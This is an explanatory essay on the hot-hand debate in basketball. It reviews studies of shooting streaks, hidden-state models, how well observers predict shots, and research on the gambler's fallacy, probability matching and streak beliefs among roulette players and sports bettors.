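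Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The Hot Hand in the Wild*, object that under this definition a player can be hot after missing half of his shots. That may be an advantage, since making half of several very difficult shots can be a better sign of form than making three easy ones. They looked only at runs of makes. They trained a neural network to estimate the chance of making each shot from its distance and type, who the shooter and the nearest defender were, how far away the defender was, how long the shooter had held the ball and how many times he had dribbled. They then simulated the shots each player took after a run of makes, as if only difficulty mattered, and compared his real hit rate with the simulated one. They also subtracted the network's error on a random sample of the same player's shots.

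The analysis covered 153 players who took at least 1,000 shots over two seasons. After three straight makes, 29 of them shot significantly better than expected, by an average of 4.4 percentage points, but the 153 players as a group averaged 2.7 points below expectation. Similarly, after one, two and four makes, some players appeared hot while the average player got worse.

Pelechrinis and Winston probably count too many players as hot. One is Kemba Walker, whose hit rate after a single make was 2.5 points above expectation over 333 shots. They report a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, but luck alone gives a hit rate over that many shots a standard error of about 2.7 points. Their test seems to leave out most of the luck in the real shots. Walker's difference after three makes is larger, at 11.3 points, but he took only 62 such shots, so its standard error is more than 6 points.

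The average player's decline is harder to dismiss as luck because it comes from thousands of shots, but defense might still explain it. Pelechrinis and Winston had no record of whether two opponents were guarding the shooter, which would make a shot harder than their network estimated. They also point out that a player may make several baskets in a row because he has found a weak defender, and so look hot without shooting any better than usual.

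Lantis and Nesson found no hot hand in their own study of games, and some sign of the opposite. They argue that the contest results make this finding more plausible. If a short walk to another rack is enough to end a hot hand among some of the best shooters in the world, we shouldn't expect it to survive the much larger changes between shots in a game.

### A run of hits is weak evidence of a hot state

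All of these comparisons use recent hits as a stand-in for being hot. As Miller and Sanjurjo argued about the Cornell data, that makes the effect look smaller than it is, and this *measurement error* can be severe.

Suppose a player is in a hot state for 15% of her shots and makes 65% of those. She makes 45% of the rest. Assume that her state changes slowly enough to be the same for a few shots in a row. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that she is hot, and from that her hit rate on the next shot:

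| Recent shots | Chance she is hot | Hit rate on next shot |
|---|---|---|
| three hits | 35% | 51.9% |
| one hit | 20% | 49.1% |
| one miss | 10% | 47.0% |
| three misses | 4% | 45.9% |

Being hot improves the player's shooting by 20 percentage points, but she shoots only 6 points better after three straight hits than after three straight misses, because even after three hits she is probably not hot. She shoots 2 points better after a single hit than after a single miss.

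There is a simple formula for the smallest of these gaps. If *p* is a player's hit rate, which drifts slowly around an average *m*, then

hit rate after a hit − hit rate after a miss = variance of *p* / (*m*(1 − *m*))

In the example, the variance is 0.0051 and *m* is 48%, which gives 0.02. Hit rates have to vary a great deal before the outcome of the last shot is much help in predicting the next.

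This argument shows that a small gap is compatible with both large but rare changes in ability and small but frequent ones, not that hot states exist. Researchers use *hidden-state models* to try to tell these two cases apart. The models treat a player's form as not directly observed, and estimate from the whole record how much it varies and how long it lasts.

Free throws suit such models well because nobody defends them and the distance never changes. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics (2026)*, a review of two journals, describes a study by Arkes of a full NBA season, in which making one free throw raised the chance of making the next by 2 to 3 percentage points. Using twelve seasons of data, Lantis and Nesson found an increase of about 2 percentage points, which rose to 4.5 after three or four makes in a row.

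*Continuous-time state-space modelling of the hot hand in basketball* (Mews and Ötting, 2020) fitted a hidden-state model to 110,513 free throws by 44 NBA players. A player's form drifts at random in the model but is pulled back toward his average. The model also accounts for the time between throws, because a player is more likely to keep his form for ten seconds than for ten minutes. It fitted the data clearly better than a model without drifting form.

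Mews and Ötting estimate that a deviation from average form shrinks to a fraction *e*^(−0.042*t*) of its size after *t* minutes of play, so half of it is gone after about 16 minutes. This half-life is very uncertain and could be as short as 6 minutes or as long as 43. A typical good spell, one standard deviation above average, raises a 78% free-throw shooter to about 84%. Mews and Ötting call the effect rather small.

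With these estimates, the formula above gives a free-throw success rate about 2 points higher after a hit than after a miss, which is very close to what the simpler studies found. A spell of form worth 5 or 6 points can therefore produce the 2-point differences in ordinary free-throw records.

A hidden-state model can also find "hot" periods that have little to do with a hot hand. In *A Bayesian hidden Markov model for assessing the hot hand phenomenon*, Calvo, Armero and Spezia (2023) fitted a model with hot and cold states to 11,042 shots by the Miami Heat in their 2005–06 championship season. They estimated that the team was hot 39% of the time and cold 61%, and described the result as more like a cold hand.

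But their estimated states hardly last. A team that is hot on one shot has a 41% chance of being hot on the next, and a cold team has a 38% chance. The current state therefore barely helps predict the next one, whereas people use "hot hand" to mean a state that lasts. The model also required the hot state to have the higher hit rate, so that the two labels would not get swapped. This is a normal precaution, but it means that the better shooting in the "hot" state was built into the model rather than found in the data. *Longitudinal Bayesian networks for assessing team performance in the National Basketball Association (2026)* proposes a related model with the same restriction, in which a team is hot or cold for a whole game.

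Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From streaks to synergies*, looked for team streaks more directly, in the results of 7,054 NBA games over six seasons. Teams won 54.5% of the games that followed a win. They treat the excess over 50% as a sign that winning makes another win more likely, but good teams win more often whatever happened in their last game. If teams' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, or about 12 wins in an 82-game season, teams would win 54.5% of games after a win even if one result had no effect on the next.

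Their other test is better because it shuffles each team's results within a season, which preserves the team's win total. Winning streaks of six games were about 15% more common than in the shuffled seasons, but long losing streaks were not clearly more common. Injuries and runs of easy opponents could also cause winning streaks, so this is weak evidence of momentum, and it doesn't directly test whether an individual shooter gets hot.

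### Do shooting drills say anything about competition?

Guy Molyneux, a reader of Gelman's blog, argued there in 2017 that the new experiments were largely irrelevant. He found it easy to believe that people get into a rhythm when they take the same shot repeatedly. But fans and players believe in a hot hand in competition, where researchers have found very little streakiness in any sport.

In response to the argument from measurement error, Molyneux wrote that large but rare hot states would have as small a total effect on games as slight but common ones. In either case, he argued, teams would do best to ignore them. But he allowed that a hot hand would matter if someone could recognize it while it was happening.

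He also doubted that harder shots and tighter defending could hide a large effect so consistently. Bocskocsky and colleagues had adjusted for both and found only a modest effect. He argued that a baseball batter can't choose a harder task when he feels hot, and that opponents can do little to move defenders toward him. Yet every attempt to find a hot hand in baseball, he said, had failed.

Joshua Miller replied in the comments that game data could not support such a strong conclusion. Simulations showed that the methods used on game records could miss hot hands even when they were both frequent and large. Every available study that removed defenders entirely had found a hot hand, including some in which players moved between shots, and NBA players in the three-point contest shot in front of a crowd with money at stake. He added that players and coaches see much more than a list of hits and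 misses, so researchers should be slow to call their beliefs a mistake.

Molyneux's claim about baseball was wrong, or at least too broad. Miller and Sanjurjo cite an analysis by Green and Zwiebel that found hot streaks in baseball. Gelman also thought baseball was a poor comparison, because a batter faces different pitches each time.

Other sports fit Molyneux's idea of rhythm fairly well. According to Lantis and Nesson, researchers have typically found hot hands in sports where athletes repeat nearly the same movement from nearly the same place, such as bowling and horseshoe pitching. They also include tennis, although tennis players face an opponent who is trying to disrupt them. Across sports as a whole the evidence is mixed, with 11 of 24 studies favoring the hot hand in a 2006 review cited by Mews and Ötting.

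Miller's reply convincingly defends the possibility that players get hot in games, but it gives no reason to think the effect there is large. The later contest analysis by Lantis and Nesson also makes it riskier to apply results from drills to games. Molyneux's practical point still holds for anyone who has only the sequence of hits and misses, since even a hot state that raises a player's chance of a hit by 20 percentage points can show up as a difference of only 2 points on the next shot. A teammate or coach might do better by watching how a player moves and what kinds of shots he is making.

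## How well do players and observers predict the next shot?

The 1985 study also tested whether players could predict the outcome of individual shots. Before each shot in the Cornell experiment, the shooter and an observer each placed a high or low bet that it would go in. A high bet won 5 cents if the shot went in and lost 4 cents if it missed. A low bet won 2 cents or lost 1.

Both bets win on a hit, but the high bet is better only when the chance of a hit is above 50%. If that chance is *p*, a high bet earns 9*p* − 4 cents on average and a low bet earns 3*p* − 1 cents. A high bet therefore counts as predicting a hit and a low bet as predicting a miss, provided the bettor isn't unusually worried about losing a few cents.

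Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky reported these average correlations:

| Who placed the bet | Correlation with the previous shot | Correlation with the shot itself |
|---|---|---|
| Shooters | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Observers | 0.42 | 0.04 |

The bettors expected streaks to continue. If hits and misses are about equally common, and high and low bets are too, a correlation of 0.40 between the bet and the previous shot means that bettors bet high after a hit or low after a miss 70% of the time. But the bets had almost no relation to the outcome of the next shot, and the researchers concluded that players could not predict their shots.

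Correlations this small don't show that the bettors' beliefs were wrong. If the last shot mattered as much as the 76ers thought, the serial correlation between shots would be 0.13. Bettors who relied only on the last shot, and whose bets had the same 0.40 correlation with it as these bettors' did, would then predict outcomes with a correlation of 0.40 × 0.13, or about 0.05. So the bettors could have been right about a fairly strong hot hand and still produced nearly the same result that was taken as evidence of an illusion.

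An observer's predictions may correlate only weakly with outcomes even if she detects the hot hand perfectly. At Miller's suggestion, Gelman simulated a shooter who makes 55% of his shots when hot and 45% otherwise, and who is hot 13% of the time. An observer who always knows which state the shooter is in gets a correlation of only 0.06 between her predictions and the outcomes, because the shooter is rarely hot and misses 45% of his shots even then. Her predictions would be right 55% of the time, compared with 53.7% if she predicted a miss every time.

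### Why does pooling the bets change the result?

The 1985 researchers tested each bettor separately. With 100 bets, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so it must be about 0.2 to be statistically significant. If every bettor had a modest ability to predict shots, with a true correlation of 0.07, only about one in nine of the individual tests would detect it.

Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets instead. Gilovich gave them the surviving records, which cover 22 of the 26 shooters and include two sets of bets for each, one by the shooter and one by the observer. Averaging over these 44 sets reduces the standard error from 0.1 to about 0.015. The average correlation was 0.07, and players shot about 7 percentage points better when the bettor had predicted a hit than a miss (p < 0.001). The 44 sets are not fully independent because the shooter and the observer bet on the same shots,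 but the correlation was about 0.07 and significant in each group separately.

Pooling doesn't explain why the average correlation for shooters' bets on themselves rose from 0.02 in the original paper to 0.07 in the reanalysis. The four shooters missing from the reanalysis could account for the rise only if their average was about −0.25, and an average of four would rarely fall below −0.1 by chance. Something else must differ between the two calculations. Two people independently entered the old records for the reanalysis, so a copying error there is unlikely. The original averages are also more favorable to the bettors than the 1985 conclusion suggests. Across all 52 bettors, the average is 0.03, about two standard errors above zero.

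As calculated earlier, the 7-point gap corresponds to a prediction rate of about 53.5% if the bettors split their bets evenly. The right bet was worth 3 cents more than the wrong one, so each bettor's information was worth about 10 cents over 100 shots.

### Did the bettors spot hot hands or follow a rule?

Miller and Sanjurjo describe their result as the first evidence that people can profit from their belief in the hot hand. But a bettor could profit without being able to tell when a shooter is hot. Miller and Sanjurjo tested a rule on the Cornell records that predicted a hit after three hits, a miss after three misses, and otherwise whichever outcome was more common for that shooter. Players shot 5.5 percentage points better when the rule predicted a hit than when it predicted a miss. Bettors who blindly applied a belief in streaks could therefore have got a gap almost as large as the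 real bettors did.

The rule would be much less accurate than the bettors, though, because its prediction changes only after one kind of streak, or on about one shot in eight. A 5.5-point gap then raises accuracy only about 1.2 points above random guessing, compared with 3.5 points for the bettors' evenly split predictions. The bettors could not have reached their accuracy using the last shot alone either, because that would require a serial correlation of about 0.17, higher than even the 76ers' estimate. They may have used longer stretches of the record, noticed something about how the player was moving, or had some luck.

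Molyneux (2017) wrote that he had seen no evidence that anyone in any sport could identify a true hot hand in real time. The Cornell bets are suggestive but don't settle the question. Miller and Sanjurjo have proposed a more direct experiment. Experienced players would predict the shots of people they know well, but only when they feel confident, and amateurs who don't know the shooters would do the same.

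That experiment would need careful scoring. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that someone who can choose when to predict can appear to beat chance on a coin by predicting a reversal after every streak. In the three-flip example used earlier to explain streak selection bias, a person who predicts tails after every head has an expected success rate of 7/12, or 58%, even though the coin is fair. Pooling the predictions from all sessions, instead of averaging the sessions' success rates, would fix the problem.

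### How accurate could an ideal observer be?

Even an ideal observer could not predict much more than 53.5% of shots correctly unless the shooter's ability changed a great deal. Two examples with a 50% shooter show this.

In the first, the observer sees only hits and misses. Suppose the shooter makes 56.5% of her shots after three straight hits and 43.5% after three straight misses, a difference of 13 points, as in the corrected Cornell data. An observer who bets on these streaks to continue is right 56.5% of the time when there is one. But only about a quarter of shots follow a streak of three or more (at Cornell it was 713 of 2,515, or 28%). If the observer has to guess on the rest, the overall prediction rate is

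0.25 × 56.5% + 0.75 × 50% = 51.6%

In the second example, the observer always knows whether the shooter is hot. The shooter is hot on 20% of her shots and makes 60% of those. She makes 47.5% of the others, which gives 50% overall. The observer predicts a hit when she is hot and a miss when she is not, and is right

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 52.5% = 54%

of the time. It would take over 600 predictions for this perfect observer's advantage over guessing to reach two standard errors.

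The shooter's ability would have to vary much more for someone who knew her state perfectly to predict 60% of her shots correctly. She could, for instance, make 60% of her shots half of the time and 40% the other half. Real observers don't know her state perfectly, so her ability would have to vary even more for them to reach 60%.

The Cornell bettors' 53.5% is close to the ceiling in the second example and well above the 51.6% in the first. The players' form may have varied more than in these examples, or the bettors may have been lucky. The range within two standard errors of 53.5% is about 52% to 55%.

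Knowing how good each shooter was would have helped the bettors more than spotting hot hands. The players' hit rates ranged from 25% to 61%. Someone who knew each player's final hit rate in advance and always predicted that player's more common outcome would have been right 58.5% of the time. Some of the accuracy above 50% is hindsight, since the same method would be right about 54% of the time even if all the players were true 50% shooters. The rest comes from real differences in ability rather than streaks.

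### Asking players how confident they are

A bet shows only whether a person thinks the chance of a hit is above or below 50%. *The elusive reality of efficacy-performance cycles in basketball shooting* (Avugos, Bar-Eli and colleagues, 2013) reports a replication of the Cornell experiment. In part of it, 58 players gave more detail by rating, from 0 to 100%, how certain they were of making the next shot. They consistently expected success to follow success, but their ratings did not predict hits or misses.

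This looks like a failure to replicate the Cornell bets, but how serious a failure depends on how the ratings were analyzed. If 58 players each rated 40 shots, a pooled test would detect a true correlation of 0.07 more than 90% of the time. A test of a single player would rarely detect it, because the standard error of a correlation over 40 shots is about 0.16.

Streak selection bias also affects the ratings. A player whose confidence follows his recent results tends to show a negative correlation between confidence and success in a short session, even if his shots are independent. If the ratings tracked the average of the last three shots, the expected correlation over 40 shots would be about −0.04. A bias of that size could hide more than half of an effect as large as the one in the Cornell bets. The study therefore provides some evidence that players' feelings about the next shot are uninformative,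 but less than it appears to.

### Do teammates know who gets hot?

Players might know which teammates tend to get hot without being able to tell when it is happening. To test this, Miller and Sanjurjo asked players on the semi-professional team in Spain to rank their teammates by how much each one's shooting percentage rises after three straight hits. The rankers did not watch the shooting experiment, so they had to rely on what they already knew about one another.

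The rankings had an average correlation of 0.60 with the measured increases (p < 0.0001). The published figure is −0.60, because a rank of 1 meant the largest increase. When players rated their teammates on a seven-point scale instead, the correlation was 0.49. Teammates also correctly identified RC, the shooter who was hot in nearly all of his sessions. In the abstract of the 2024 version, Miller and Sanjurjo conclude that expert observers can predict which shooters get the hottest.

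A correlation of 0.60 is impressive, especially because the measured increases were noisy. But the rankers all judged the same few shooters. If they mostly agreed with one another, perhaps because everyone on the team knew about RC, their rankings are closer to one test than to many. With eight shooters, a single correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The experiment needs repeating with other teams.

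If the result holds up, it matters for coaching. Many players in these experiments shot worse after recent success, so a coach who responds to every player's streaks in the same way will often be wrong. Knowing which one or two players to watch could help, even if the coach can recognize a hot spell only from the run of hits.

### Predicting a shot while watching it

All of the predictions described so far came before the shot. Researchers have also asked people to predict a shot's outcome during or just after the shooting movement, which is a very different task.

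An observer can use a player's past outcomes to estimate how likely she is to shoot well, and her movement to judge how well she has shot this time. Once the ball leaves her hand, its speed, angle and direction almost completely determine whether it goes in. Someone who watched each release could therefore predict her shots even if her hits and misses were as independent as coin flips, so success at such predictions isn't evidence of a hot hand.

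Jagacinski, Newell and Isaac collected their 1979 shooting records to study this kind of prediction in *Predicting the Success of a Basketball Shot at Various Stages of Execution*. The records later proved useful for studying streaks.

The review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine* describes the best-known later experiment, in which Aglioti and colleagues (2008) showed films of free throws to expert players, to coaches and sports journalists with similar experience of watching, and to novices. The viewers pressed a key to say whether the ball would go in or miss, or that they didn't know. The players were better than both other groups at predicting successful shots before the ball had left the shooter's hand. This suggests that playing teaches people to read a shooter's body in a way that watching does not.

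Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results on basketball players' action*, got a less striking result with 88 men. Collegiate and recreational players predicted free throws reliably better than non-athletes only when they saw the ball falling toward the basket, not while the shooter was moving or the ball was rising or at its highest point. Most of their advantage seems to have come from judging the flight of the ball. The result may be less striking because collegiate players are less expert than the players in the 2008 experiment.

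An advantage on successful shots alone is also hard to interpret. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* notes that several studies found experts to be better than novices only at predicting shots that went in. Someone who says "in" every time predicts all successful shots correctly but no misses. To show skill, a person must say "in" more often for shots that go in than for shots that miss.

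*Influence of skill level on predicting the success of one's own basketball* (Maglott, Chiasson and Shull, 2019) tested how well 20 collegiate and 20 recreational players could predict the results of their own free throws. Each player took 30 shots, wearing glasses that turned opaque just after they released the ball and earphones playing white noise, so they could neither see nor hear the result. After each shot they said "in" or "out". The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the group averages above them.

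| | Collegiate | Recreational |
|---|---|---|
| Shots made | 50% | 32% |
| Made shots called "in" | 82% | 58% |
| Missed shots called "in" | 59% | 48% |
| Predictions that were correct | 61.5% | 54% |
| Correct if always naming the more common outcome | 50% | 68% |

The collegiate players recognized 41% of their misses. They said "in" about 70% of the time, and if they had said it at random that often, they would have recognized only about 30% of their misses. They did about 11 points better than that, so they knew something about their shots. The researchers described 41% as worse than chance because they compared it with 50%, which is the wrong comparison for players who said "in" so often.

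The collegiate players made about 58% of the shots they called "in" and about 31% of those they called "out", a gap of 28 points. For the Cornell bettors, who had to predict before the shot, the same gap was 7 points. The comparison is rough because the players and shots were different, but it suggests that feeling the shot leave your hand is much more informative than anything you know beforehand.

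The recreational players would have done better by always saying "out". They called about half of their shots "in" but made only a third. After allowing for the collegiate players' tendency to say "in", the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how well they told hits from misses. With 30 shots per player, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

In *Outcome prediction abilities of basketball players shooting free throws* (2025), Junge-Bornholt, Wachsmann and colleagues collected many more predictions per person. Nineteen experienced players took 500 free throws each and predicted the outcome of every second shot, wearing goggles that a motion-capture system closed at the moment of release. They predicted significantly better than chance, though they were biased toward saying "hit", which they also said faster and louder than "miss".

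According to the researchers, a player can't judge a shot from one feature of the movement, because a slightly different speed can compensate for a slightly wrong release angle. The player has to combine several sensations to predict where the ball will go. This takes time, and the researchers suggest that the prediction becomes more accurate as the player gets more information.

The chance rate used here is the accuracy expected from someone who says "hit" as often as the player did, but at random. This is easier to beat than the accuracy of always naming the more common outcome. For example, a 75% shooter who says "hit" before 85% of her shots has a chance rate of 67.5%. If she predicts 70% of her shots correctly, she has shown some insight, but she would have scored 75% by saying "hit" every time.

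Watching could also help an observer spot a hot hand before the next shot. A record of hits and misses doesn't distinguish a shot that drops cleanly through the net from one that bounces in off the rim, but an experienced observer can see that the first was better. After several shots, she might have a much better idea of the player's form than someone who had only the record. This is a plausible explanation for the Cornell bettors' success, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

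### Is the belief justified, and is it the right strength?

According to Data Colada, a blog about behavioral research, the 1985 paper claims both that the hot hand is close to zero and that people see more of it than there is. The reanalysis contradicts only the first claim. Data Colada considers the second more important for behavioral science and prefers the economist Matthew Rabin's term "hot hand bias", which allows for a real effect that people exaggerate.

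*Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* also accepts both the 1985 finding that people see hot hands in completely random sequences and the evidence that people overrate the hot hand. It suggests that people tend to exaggerate any effect once they believe it isn't zero.

The Cornell bettors predicted shots better than they would have by guessing, which supports the claim that believing in the hot hand is justified. Their bets can't show whether they believed in it too strongly, because someone with a wildly exaggerated belief could place the same bets as someone with an accurate one.

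Survey estimates of the hot hand look too large. Fans' answers implied that players shoot 19 percentage points better after a hit than after a miss, and the 76ers' answers implied 13. The measured gaps are about 2 points for NBA free throws and 5 to 6 in the three-point contest. Neither setting quite matches the ordinary shots that fans and players had in mind, but it would be surprising if the true gap for those shots were several times larger.

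However, people may not act on the beliefs they report in surveys. In a 2009 experiment, the economist Justin Rao paid people for correct predictions. Some of them had said in a survey that a player is more likely to make a shot after one hit. In the experiment, these same people became more likely to predict a miss after one hit, and expected the player to stay hot only after longer streaks.

Miller and Sanjurjo think it possible, "perhaps even likely", that professionals sometimes see a hot hand that isn't there, but they don't think the existing evidence clearly shows that professionals' beliefs are poorly calibrated. Their view is reasonable about how professionals make decisions, which nobody has tested well, but it is too generous about the 76ers' numerical estimates.

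In the comments on Gelman's simulation, Miller granted that never believing in the hot hand might be a safer rule for coaches than always believing in it. But he pointed out that coaches don't have to follow either rule.

The Spanish players' answers suggest that people can know something about hot hands without being able to quantify it. Besides ranking and rating their teammates, the players estimated how many percentage points each one's shooting improved during a streak. Unlike the rankings, these estimates had no significant correlation with the real changes, and they did not agree significantly with the same players' rankings either.

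## How well do people predict sequences produced by chance?

No strategy predicts a fair coin correctly more than 50% of the time in the long run, so experiments with coins and roulette wheels measure people's beliefs about chance rather than their skill at prediction.

When one outcome is more common than the other, it becomes possible to predict badly. Suppose a machine lights a red lamp on 70% of trials and a green lamp on 30%, and the trials are independent. Someone who always predicts red is right 70% of the time. Many people instead predict red on about 70% of trials and green on the rest, which psychologists call *probability matching*. Their red predictions come true 70% of the time and their green ones 30% of the time, so altogether they are right

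0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%

of the time. Each switch from red to green lowers the chance of being right from 70% to 30%, whatever came before it.

In the classic experiments of the mid-twentieth century, participants guessed which of two lights would come on next, often for hundreds of trials, and tended to end up guessing each light about as often as it came on. They also tended to switch their guess after the same light had come on several times in a row. Boredom may be part of the reason, since repeating one guess hundreds of times is dull. But when Gal and Baron (1996) asked people how to earn the most money in such a task, the answers relied on the gambler's fallacy. Practice seems to help, since several early studies found that people stopped reacting to recent outcomes in experiments of 1,000 trials or more.

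### Why do people save unlikely predictions for later?

People start to favor the less likely outcome even when they haven't seen any results. Silverman and Barnea's *The Prediction Order Effect* reports six preregistered experiments in which 7,955 participants made several predictions in a row without learning any of the outcomes.

In one experiment, 178 students predicted the color of a ball drawn from each of three jars. Two jars were more than 80% red, and the third held 27 red balls and 23 black ones. When the third jar came first, 5.6% of the students predicted black, compared with 42.7% when it came last. The table shows the share who predicted the less likely outcome in this experiment and three others.

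| Event | Predicted first | Predicted last |
|---|---|---|
| Jar of 27 red and 23 black balls | 5.6% | 42.7% |
| Cricket match, with 5 cents for each correct prediction | 31.3% | 55.3% |
| Event of the same kind as the others | 10.4% | 27.4% |
| Event of a different kind from the others | 9.6% | 12.2% |
| Jar, with no explanation of independence | 7.8% | 35.7% |
| Jar, after an explanation of independence | 7.9% | 24.6% |

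Silverman and Barnea think people expect a small set of events to include some unlikely outcomes. Someone who has already predicted red twice feels that a black ball should turn up somewhere. This resembles the gambler's fallacy, except that no red ball has appeared. The effect nearly disappeared when the last event was of a different kind, such as a basketball game after two jars, which fits this explanation.

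Another possible reason is that 23 black balls look like a lot after two jars with eight or nine. But when Silverman and Barnea asked a separate group to judge the chance of black instead of predicting a color, the order of the jars made no significant difference. The effect was much smaller, however, in an experiment where all the events had similar odds. Among 3,001 people predicting three basketball games in random order, the share picking the lower-ranked team rose only from 8.7% in the first prediction to 11.9% in the third. Contrast with the earlier jars may therefore explain some of the large effect in the jar experiments.

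Explaining independence reduced the effect by about 40%, from 28 percentage points to 17. Either the explanation didn't fully convince people, or some of them like to vary their answers.

The mistake lowers accuracy only a little when the odds are nearly even. Students who saw the 27-to-23 jar first had an expected prediction rate of 53.6%, and those who saw it last had a rate of 50.6%. Always predicting red would have given 54%.

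### When do people expect a streak to end?

People can expect a run of one outcome to end while expecting their own run of correct predictions to continue, even though both are as random as coin tosses. Thirty-two students at City University in London each made 200 predictions in a computer version of roulette with only red and blue, winning or losing 5 pence each time. They also rated their confidence in each prediction. The students were less likely to predict a color the longer its run had lasted. Their confidence in the next prediction rose as they made more correct predictions in a row, at least for runs of up to four.

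Both sequences were random, with a 50% chance of each outcome. The students acted as though the wheel's outcomes had to balance out and as though they themselves could have hot streaks. One explanation is that people learn different expectations from experience. Human performance often comes in good and bad spells, while many natural supplies run down as you use them, just as taking red sweets from a bag leaves fewer red ones.

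A second experiment supported this idea. Students saw sequences of 21 symbols and judged whether each came from a chance device, such as a coin, or a skilled performer, such as a basketball player. They tended to attribute streaky sequences to the player and frequently alternating ones to the coin. Sequences that alternated half the time, as a fair coin's do on average, looked to them more like a player's.

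People in such tasks tend toward the gambler's fallacy but don't always follow it. *Opioidergic and dopaminergic manipulation of gambling tendencies* reports that male recreational gamblers playing a laboratory roulette game chose a color 50.9% of the time after a short run of that color and 43.1% after a longer run.

Burns and Corpus (2004), in *Randomness and inductions from streaks*, compared predictions about a roulette wheel, a competitive car salesman and someone's little sister shooting baskets. They told participants that each had produced both outcomes equally often in 100 past trials. People expected streaks to continue when they considered the process non-random and to end when they considered it random. This suggests that people expect a hot hand from a human performer only if they also think something other than chance affects the results.

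But in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie point out a flaw in the comparison. Burns and Corpus described the salesman and the sister as trying to improve, and didn't make clear whether the 50% rate would stay the same. Participants could reasonably have expected a person's success rate to change more than a wheel's.

To separate these influences, Rao and Hastie gave people the same base-rate information about three sources: a bingo cage of red and blue balls, an investment analyst whose portfolio rose or fell, and a company whose share price rose or fell. Across six experiments, 1,351 people each saw 18 sequences of eight outcomes and predicted the ninth. Six of the sequences ended in streaks of two to seven. In each pair of experiments, one group gave a probability and the other chose an outcome.

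In the first pair, participants knew nothing about the base rate. For all three sources, most participants came to expect a streak to continue as it got longer. In the version with probabilities, each extra outcome in the streak raised the average estimate by about 5 percentage points. A minority, including 20% of those who saw the bingo cage, instead came to expect the streak to end.

In the second pair, participants learned that the base rate was exactly 50%. They expected the bingo cage's streaks to reverse, whatever their length, and only 20 to 30% of those who had to choose an outcome predicted that the streak would continue. Their expectation that the analyst's or the company's streak would continue still grew with its length, but more slowly than before.

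In the third pair, participants learned that the base rate was equally likely to be 25%, 50% or 75%. The differences between the three sources mostly disappeared, and people expected longer streaks to continue whether a machine, a person or a market had produced them.

Expecting a streak to continue is correct in this last case. Suppose a machine picks one of three cages at random, with 25%, 50% or 75% red balls, and then draws four reds in a row, replacing the ball each time. The cage is probably the one with the most red, and Bayes' rule gives

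chance of another red = (0.25⁵ + 0.5⁵ + 0.75⁵) / (0.25⁴ + 0.5⁴ + 0.75⁴) ≈ 70%

The draws from each cage are independent, but you can infer from the streak which cage you probably have. The participants' estimates were close to the Bayesian answers, except that those who saw the analyst overestimated the chance of continuation by about 10 points after long streaks. This overestimate didn't appear when people chose an outcome instead of giving a probability.

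Only the predictions for the 50% bingo cage were clearly wrong. Participants had to show they understood that the machine replaced every ball, yet many still expected reversals. The predictions for the 50% analyst are harder to fault, because an analyst who succeeds half the time overall can still have good and bad years, and nobody told participants otherwise.

### How can the same belief produce both fallacies?

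Rao and Hastie favor an explanation by the economist Matthew Rabin. In his model, people treat a random device as if it drew balls from a small urn without putting them back. If the urn starts with five red balls and five blue ones, only two of the seven balls left after three reds are red, so the chance of another red seems to be 29% instead of 50%.

Someone who holds this belief will also be too surprised by long streaks. The chance of drawing five reds in a row from that urn is 1 in 252, while the chance of a fair coin landing heads five times in a row is 1 in 32. If she isn't certain that the urn is half red, she will conclude too quickly that it is mostly red and start betting that the streak will continue. The model therefore predicts that people will commit the gambler's fallacy when they are sure of the base rate, and will increasingly expect streaks to continue when they are unsure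 of it.

Bradley (2024), in *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events*, tested people's predictions when they had no reason to doubt that a sequence was random. He told 201 online participants, truthfully, that they would see simulated flips of a fair coin and that each flip was independent of the rest. They saw 14 flips at a time and answered 60 questions about the fifteenth. They bet on heads or tails in half of the questions, and in the other half they estimated how often heads would come next among all sequences that began with the same 14 flips.

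The same people showed opposite biases in the two tasks. When they saw the flips as letters, each additional head among the last four made them about 5 percentage points less likely to bet on heads. But their estimates of how often heads would come next rose by about 1.6 points for each additional head among the middle four flips.

Some participants may have misread the frequency question as asking about the overall share of heads, which would lead them to give a higher number after seeing more heads. Bradley worded the question to rule out this reading, but people who answer dozens of similar questions quickly don't always read carefully. The incentives were also tiny, since a biased answer typically cost a fraction of a cent.

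About a fifth of the participants estimated 50% every time, and 18 of the 201 gave the best possible answer to every question, including the bets. Telling people the truth about a coin is therefore not enough to make most of them act on it. In all three of Rao and Hastie's comparisons, people predicted more reversals when they had to pick an outcome than when they gave a probability, which agrees with Bradley's results. A game in which players call the next flip is likely to bring out the gambler's fallacy more strongly than a survey about probabilities.

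### What do gamblers do with their own money?

An American roulette wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black and two green, so someone who always bets on red wins 47.4% of the time. No choice of numbers improves a player's prospects, because nearly every bet loses 5.26% of the stake on average.

Security tapes from a casino in Reno, Nevada, recorded 139 gamblers betting over 904 roulette spins. Among the gamblers whose bets showed a pattern, about half avoided numbers that had come up often while they were at the table, and the rest favored them. Averaging over all the players would have hidden both habits.

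The players were less evenly divided in how they reacted to their own results. Sixty-two bet on more numbers after a win than after a loss, and 32 bet on fewer. As in the London experiment, the players who avoided recent numbers were more likely to bet on more numbers after winning. But a player who has just won has more chips, so betting on more numbers doesn't prove that he felt lucky.

The evidence from lotteries is also mixed. Earlier research on lotteries in the United States found that players avoid recent winning numbers, while Kong, Granic and colleagues (2019) found lottery markets where past winning numbers attracted a larger share of later bets. Either habit can cost players money when winners share a fixed pot. If most players avoid last week's number, someone who picks it is no more likely to win, but would share the prize with fewer people.

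### Why did winning sports bettors keep winning?

Xu and Harvey (2014) analyzed 565,915 sports bets that 776 online gamblers made in 2010. The gamblers won about 48% of their bets overall, but their win rate rose with each consecutive win, to 49% after one, 57% after two, 67% after three and 72% after four. A journalist quoted in The Dish's *Why Winners Keep Winning* (2014) wrote that the study "seems to confirm" the gamblers' theory of the hot hand.

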